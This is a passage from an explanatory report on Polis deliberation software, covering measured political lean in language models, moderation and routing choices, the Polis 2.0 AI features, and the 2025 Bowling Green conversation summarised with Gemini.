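This comes to about 0.013 for Claude, and the same formula gives 0.016 for Group 0. Their mean is about 0.015. The square root of that is the distance, 0.12, and the similarity is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. The same steps for Group 1 give a distance of 0.37 and a similarity of 0.63.

Claude's votes were closer overall to those of Group 0, the more progressive group (P = 1.86 × 10⁻⁴). A difference that large would be very unlikely if Claude were equally close to both groups. The P-value doesn't measure how strong the lean was, and the test treats each statement as separate evidence although many overlapped. Claude also passed less often than Group 0 did, which is odd because it has no experience of living in Bowling Green. The prompt may have discouraged passing, since it started Claude's answer with "If had to select one of the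 options".

The method's advantage is that it measures bias relative to the people taking part. A lean that matters in Kentucky might not show up in a city where the groups divide over something else. But the experiment did not test whether Claude's lean affected its summaries, and a model could vote with one group and still describe both groups fairly.

### Political lean in newer models

Most recent measurements also find models to the left of centre. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in role-played scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven leaned left, including Claude at about 25. Grok averaged about −8, which was not significantly different from zero. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites a 2025 test by the company Promptfoo, in which every leading model scored left of centre on 2,500 political statements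 and Claude Opus 4 was the closest to neutral.

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest successor to the Polis test. It compared models' votes on more than 15,000 motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments with the parties' votes. The models were in the centre or centre-left and agreed least with right-wing conservative parties. The models tested were small or old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

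*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) found a lean in the opposite direction when the model matched other people's views to a party instead of giving its own. Gemini 3 Flash recommended a party to 6,022 German survey respondents based on their policy preferences. It chose the far-right AfD much more often than the study's expert-based benchmark did, and almost never chose the left-wing party Die Linke. An organiser who wants to use a model to predict votes therefore needs to check its errors for each opinion group, because the model's own votes may not reveal them.

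### Removing only abuse

The job of Polis moderators is to protect participants from abuse and save them time. To save time, the Polis team used to recommend removing duplicate and off-topic statements. While working on the 2023 paper, the team changed its mind and argued that moderators should remove only abusive statements and leave the rest to statement routing.

They had seen moderators delete reasonable statements that challenged the assumptions behind an organiser's question. Small differences in wording can also change how people vote, so deleting a "duplicate" may remove the version that would have found support. They thought this was most likely to hurt marginalised people, whose wording might not appeal to a moderator from a more privileged background. Truly off-topic statements were rare, and participants could pass on them.

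To deal with abuse, the team proposed a compromise between the strict and permissive moderation settings. A language model would check each new statement, hold anything potentially hateful for a person to review, and let everything else appear at once. New ideas would reach voters faster than under strict moderation, with less risk than under the permissive setting. The team did not test this. An obvious test would measure whether the model held back harmless statements in slang or dialect more often than other harmless statements, which would bring back the unfairness the team wanted to remove.

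Gelauff's data offer some evidence that voters can do part of the moderators' work. He looked at 1,212 statements that organisers had rejected after at least ten other participants had voted on them. Participants passed on these statements more often than on similar ones in the same conversations, by 6.7 percentage points, but did not disagree with them significantly more often. Participants apparently found many of the rejected statements unclear or irrelevant too. The comparison leaves out statements that a strict moderator blocked before anyone could see and vote on them, which are the cases where a moderator had the most power.

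Relying on passes also gives early voters a lot of power. If the first three people to see a statement all pass, the routing formula cuts its priority to about one-eightieth of a new statement's. A good but clumsily worded idea could disappear almost as thoroughly as if a moderator had deleted it, without anyone deciding to remove it.

### Duplicates and personalised routing

If duplicates stay in, the software has to recognise them. Small and colleagues suggested using embeddings to find statements on similar subjects. Routing could then avoid showing someone several versions of the same complaint, and Polis could give similar statements less weight when it draws the opinion map.

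Embeddings capture the subject of a statement much better than the position it takes on that subject. The team found that a claim and its negation had almost identical embeddings. "The city should build more bike lanes" and "The city should not build more bike lanes" would look like duplicates, so Polis might show a participant only one side of the argument. Newer methods have reduced the problem but not removed it. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) improved models' handling of negation by about four to five points, and *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) still describes distinguishing opposing arguments on the same topic as the main challenge.

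Votes can solve much of this, since people who agree with one of the bike-lane statements will usually disagree with the other. But the software must decide whether a statement is a duplicate when it is new and has no votes. The other suggestion, asking a language model, would work before anyone has voted. Embeddings could pick out the likely matches, so the model would only have to check those.

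They also wanted to choose statements for each participant, for example those where the model's predictions of that person's vote were least certain. Polis had always avoided this because the vote totals would then depend on who had seen each statement. At any given moment, a statement had the same relative chance of being shown to each participant.

Suppose two opinion groups have 100 members each, and 90% of the first and 30% of the second would agree with a statement. If everyone votes, agreement is 60%. If personalised routing shows the statement to only 80 people from the first group and 20 from the second, agreement is 78%, although everyone's opinions are the same in both cases.

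The proposed solution was to infer the missing votes and report the corrected totals. In this example, it would be enough to weight each group's percentage by the group's size, which gives 60% again without a language model. Inference would be needed if routing also selected particular kinds of people within a group. The corrected totals would then be only as fair as the predictions, and if the model misjudged a small group, the published result would include that error.

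## Which AI features has Polis adopted since 2023?

Since 2023, developers have written code that sorts Polis statements by topic, and the platform has tried out reports written by an LLM. It is unclear how many organisers use either. In the best-documented case, a 2025 conversation in Bowling Green, the language model came from Google and was used after voting had ended.

### What Polis 2.0 contains

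Colin Megill presented "Polis 2.0" in 2025 at TICTeC, a conference on civic technology. The listing in mySociety's *Q&A for ‘Tech for deliberation and participation’ TICTeC 2025 session* describes the talk as a launch but titles it a "sneak preview". A post in the forum thread *About Pol.is* dates the talk to 11 June. The post's writer found no numbered release of the software, only a message from the Polis account on X that version 2.0 had a new way to export data. "Polis 2.0" therefore seems to be a name for a set of additions rather than a version that every organiser switched to on one day.

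The clearest list of the AI features comes from someone outside the Project. Simon Wright has run Polis conversations in New Zealand since 2016, and Wright (2024), in *Pol.is and the Quest for Public Deliberation at Scale*, sorts the new features into two stages. (His slides carry the date April 2024 but cite a 2025 survey, so they are probably a year younger.)

| Feature | Stage |
|---|---|
| Narrative reports that an LLM writes while the conversation is running | Polis 2.0, with a beta example |
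| A new visualisation of the results | Polis 2.0, with a beta example |
| LLM recommendations on which statements to accept or remove | Planned for "Polis 2.X" |
| LLM help for participants who are writing statements | Planned for "Polis 2.X" |

Wright also notes that Polis is free but that fees for the AI features are coming. The Project doesn't advertise any of these features in its list of services. It offers the hosted platform free to non-profit, public and academic institutions. Its staff also offer to do much the same work that the new software is meant to automate, helping with anything the standard report can't explain, including the analysis of subtopics.

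Second-hand descriptions of Polis 2.0 list more features than Wright does: reports with a citation for each clause, consensus statements for each topic, toxicity flags, automatic translation, and a tool that splits long documents into statements people can vote on. None of these appears in the Project's list of services either, so they are best treated as announced until the Project documents them.

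Connor wrote in 2026 that Polis does not currently use language models. This is true of the core of the platform, which still computes opinion groups and consensus scores from votes using fairly simple statistics. But Wright had already linked to an example of an LLM-written report. Both accounts can be correct if the reports are an optional feature that ordinary conversations don't use, which would also explain why the Project doesn't list them.

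The label "AI" doesn't show whether Polis uses an LLM, because people also applied it to Polis's statistics. A copy of the Polis README, the developers' introduction to the code, calls Polis "an AI powered sentiment gathering platform" but doesn't describe any feature that uses an LLM. It does mention Delphi, a machine-learning service that contains the code for sorting statements by topic.

### Grouping statements by meaning

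*Polis 2.0 Pipeline*, a public notebook, runs this code from a modified copy of the Polis software on the statements from a real conversation. The full process has four steps:

1. A model computes an embedding for each statement. The notebook uses a small model, about 91 megabytes, which would run on an ordinary laptop.
2. A method called UMAP finds each statement's nearest neighbours among the embeddings. It then places all the statements on a two-dimensional map so that neighbours stay close together.
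3. A clustering algorithm called EVōC groups the statements at several levels of detail. At the broadest level, a group might cover transport. At a finer level, it might split into parking, buses and bike lanes.
4. Each group gets a name. An LLM can do this by reading some of the statements in the group.

The notebook stops before the fourth step. Its groups have placeholder names made of a zoom level and a number, and are marked "not real topics yet" in a code comment. The first three steps don't need a model that can write text, so an organiser could use them and say, with some justification, that no LLM had processed the conversation.

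Each point on this map is a statement, with statements about the same subject close together, whereas the older map shows participants, with people who voted alike close together. Embeddings handle negation poorly, but that isn't a problem here because a topic should contain both sides of an argument.

Sorting comments by meaning can begin before anybody has voted. But it loses one advantage of the original design, which could run in Traditional Chinese without any changes. The quality of the new topics is limited by how well the embedding model handles the language people write in.

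The notebook also colours the map by moderation status, so an organiser can see where the rejected statements fall. If moderators had removed most of the statements on one subject, the organiser would see it at once. This is an easy way to check for the moderator bias that worried Small and colleagues in 2023.

### If participants choose their topics

A list of topics could also help people find their way through a conversation with thousands of statements. Those who care about schools, for example, could go straight to the statements about schools. But the votes on each topic would then come mainly from people interested in it, whose views may differ from everyone else's.

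Suppose 1,000 people take part, split into two opinion groups of 500 that each include 50 keen cyclists. One statement proposes replacing the parking on Main Street with a bike lane. If everyone voted on it, 90% of the cyclists and 30% of the others would agree.

| | Votes in each opinion group | Agreement | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes | 180 of 500 agree | 36% | (181/502)² ≈ 0.13 |
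| All the cyclists and 50 others in each group vote | 60 of 100 agree | 60% | (61/102)² ≈ 0.36 |

The proposal goes from losing badly to winning comfortably, and its consensus score almost triples, though nobody has changed their mind. Weighting the results by opinion group would not correct this, because the cyclists are spread evenly across both groups, so both groups' results are off by the same amount.

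Organisers could limit the damage by continuing to show everyone some statements chosen at random from all topics and calculating the overall totals from those votes alone. They could also publish the number of voters for each topic. A planned Polis feature might also help. In *Integrating Polis with Citizens Assemblies*, a guide published by the Project, Barry mentions a forthcoming "importance" feature that shows which topics matter most to participants. If Polis recorded this for each voter, an analyst could check whether people who care about a topic vote differently from people who don't.

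### Bowling Green in 2025

Bowling Green held its second large Polis conversation, "What Could BG Be?", seven years after the first. Warren County, which surrounds the city, has about 150,000 residents and is expected to have 233,000 by 2050, according to its *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026). County leaders wanted ideas for managing the growth.

Innovation Engine, a local consultancy, ran the project. One of its founding partners, Sam Ford, had also helped to run the 2018 conversation. The Computational Democracy Project provided Polis, and Jigsaw provided Sensemaker, its open-source tool, which used Google's Gemini models to sort the ideas and write summaries.

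The organisers' report, *We Asked. You answered*, counts 7,890 participants and 1,034,868 votes between 14 February and 17 March 2025. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* gives a final tally of 3,940 ideas from participants. The average participant cast about 131 votes, compared with 111 in 2018. But there were more than six times as many statements to vote on, so about 97% of the vote matrix was empty, up from 82%.

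Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* puts turnout at about one in ten Bowling Green residents. But the whole county could take part, and the 7,890 participants were about 5% of its population, which is still far above the usual turnout for such exercises. The organisers stored no demographic data, so nobody can say which residents were missing.

Jigsaw calls the project the largest town hall in US history, a loose use of the term because participants could not reply to each other. Barry describes a larger use of Polis, a United Nations project that put a question about climate change to 30,000 young people in Asia.

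Ten days before the conversation ended, moderators had removed more than a third of the statements, "primarily for redundancy", Horowitz (2025) reported in *BG 2050*, in the Bowling Green Daily News. Participants had submitted about 5,500 statements, and nearly 3,500 remained. The Polis team had advised in 2023 that moderators remove only abuse, but in a conversation this size the organisers evidently preferred to save voters' time.

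### What the summaries were like

Sensemaker sorted the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics. The subtopic counts add up to 3,948, only eight more than the number of ideas, so it must have filed almost every idea in just one place. This keeps the report tidy, but a planner who read only the "Housing" section could miss most of what residents wrote about homelessness. The homelessness subtopic there has 21 ideas, while a subtopic on homelessness and social services under "Public Safety & Services" has 59.

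The short summaries at the top of the report are vague. On transport, residents' statements "emphasized improving roads and traffic flow", and on public safety they "addressed crime and policing". Like Claude's first summaries in 2023, the public safety summary names the subject without giving anyone's position on it. Better models were available by 2025, but summarizing several hundred ideas in two sentences leaves little room for detail.

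Sensemaker also rates the level of agreement in each subtopic from "low" to "high". According to Jigsaw's documentation, the software calculates the share of statements in each subtopic that count as common ground, then compares the subtopics with one another. The ratings are therefore relative, so some subtopics could be rated "low" even in a town that agreed about nearly everything.

Claims about the time saved vary. Jigsaw says the tool produced insights "in minutes rather than months", while Apolitical puts the equivalent human work at days or weeks. Google Cloud, which sells access to Gemini, gives a figure of 28 days and reports that 83% of surveyed residents were positive. These figures on speed and satisfaction do not show that the topics were sensible or the summaries accurate. People would have to check both against the statements.

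People did much of the interpretation later, and it took them much longer than minutes. In April 2026, more than a year after the vote, local planners had *Community Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which matches the results to the sections of the county's next official plan. It uses a "consensus index", based on how evenly support or opposition is spread across groups of respondents, to separate ideas that most people disliked from ideas that divided them. This keeps some of Polis's original focus on agreement between groups.

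The planning document is also far more specific than the AI summaries. Residents wanted protected and continuous bike lanes, for example, but were less sure about projects that needed large tax increases or took space from cars. They strongly favoured passenger rail to Nashville and tended to dislike the idea of branding Bowling Green as an "AI capital".

It is unclear how much the votes influenced the final recommendations. Eight groups of volunteers combined the public's ideas with their own and gave Warren County nine priorities in April 2026. The first is to tell a consistent story about the region. Others cover childcare, housing, health and a better riverfront, all of which residents had raised. Traffic congestion was one of residents' most immediate concerns, according to the planning analysis, but it does not appear in the short descriptions of the nine priorities.

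In Anthropic's best-known use of Polis, in 2023, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans which principles a language model should follow. People wrote and voted on the statements, and language models took no part in the deliberation. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting principles.

### What became of the 2023 safeguards?

The Bowling Green organisers documented some of the safeguards that Small and colleagues proposed, but Wright's outline of Polis 2.0 contains very little about them.

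| Safeguard | Bowling Green, 2025 | Polis 2.0, as Wright outlines it |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Volunteers studied the results before making recommendations | Moderation advice takes the form of "recommendations", which implies that a person decides |
| Correction by participants | None during the conversation, because Sensemaker ran after it closed | Not mentioned |
| Disclosure | An asterisk marks each AI-written summary | Not mentioned |
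| No simulated voters | The organisers describe only votes by residents | No simulated voters mentioned |

Most of the human review in Bowling Green took place after publication. The organisers warned that the report's "conclusions should be verified before use for decision making", which leaves the checking to its users. The published data set makes this possible, but a resident who reads only the summary is unlikely to go through 3,940 ideas to check it.

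Live reports would suit the plan for participants to make corrections much better, because people could object while the conversation was still open. But an early summary could influence the people who vote later, and a mistake in it would reach them before anyone had corrected it.

The planned help with writing statements raises a problem that the 2023 proposals for disclosure did not cover, because they assumed that either a person or a model had written each statement. Suppose somebody types an angry complaint about Scottsville Road and accepts a model's offer to make it clearer. The result is the person's idea, partly in the model's words, and if the model has softened it, other people will vote on a milder opinion than the person holds. Translating a statement, or splitting a long submission into several short ones, could alter it in the same way. Polis could keep the original text next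 to the edited version and let the author approve the change before anyone votes. Barry still assigns human facilitators to rephrase text that a group has written together.
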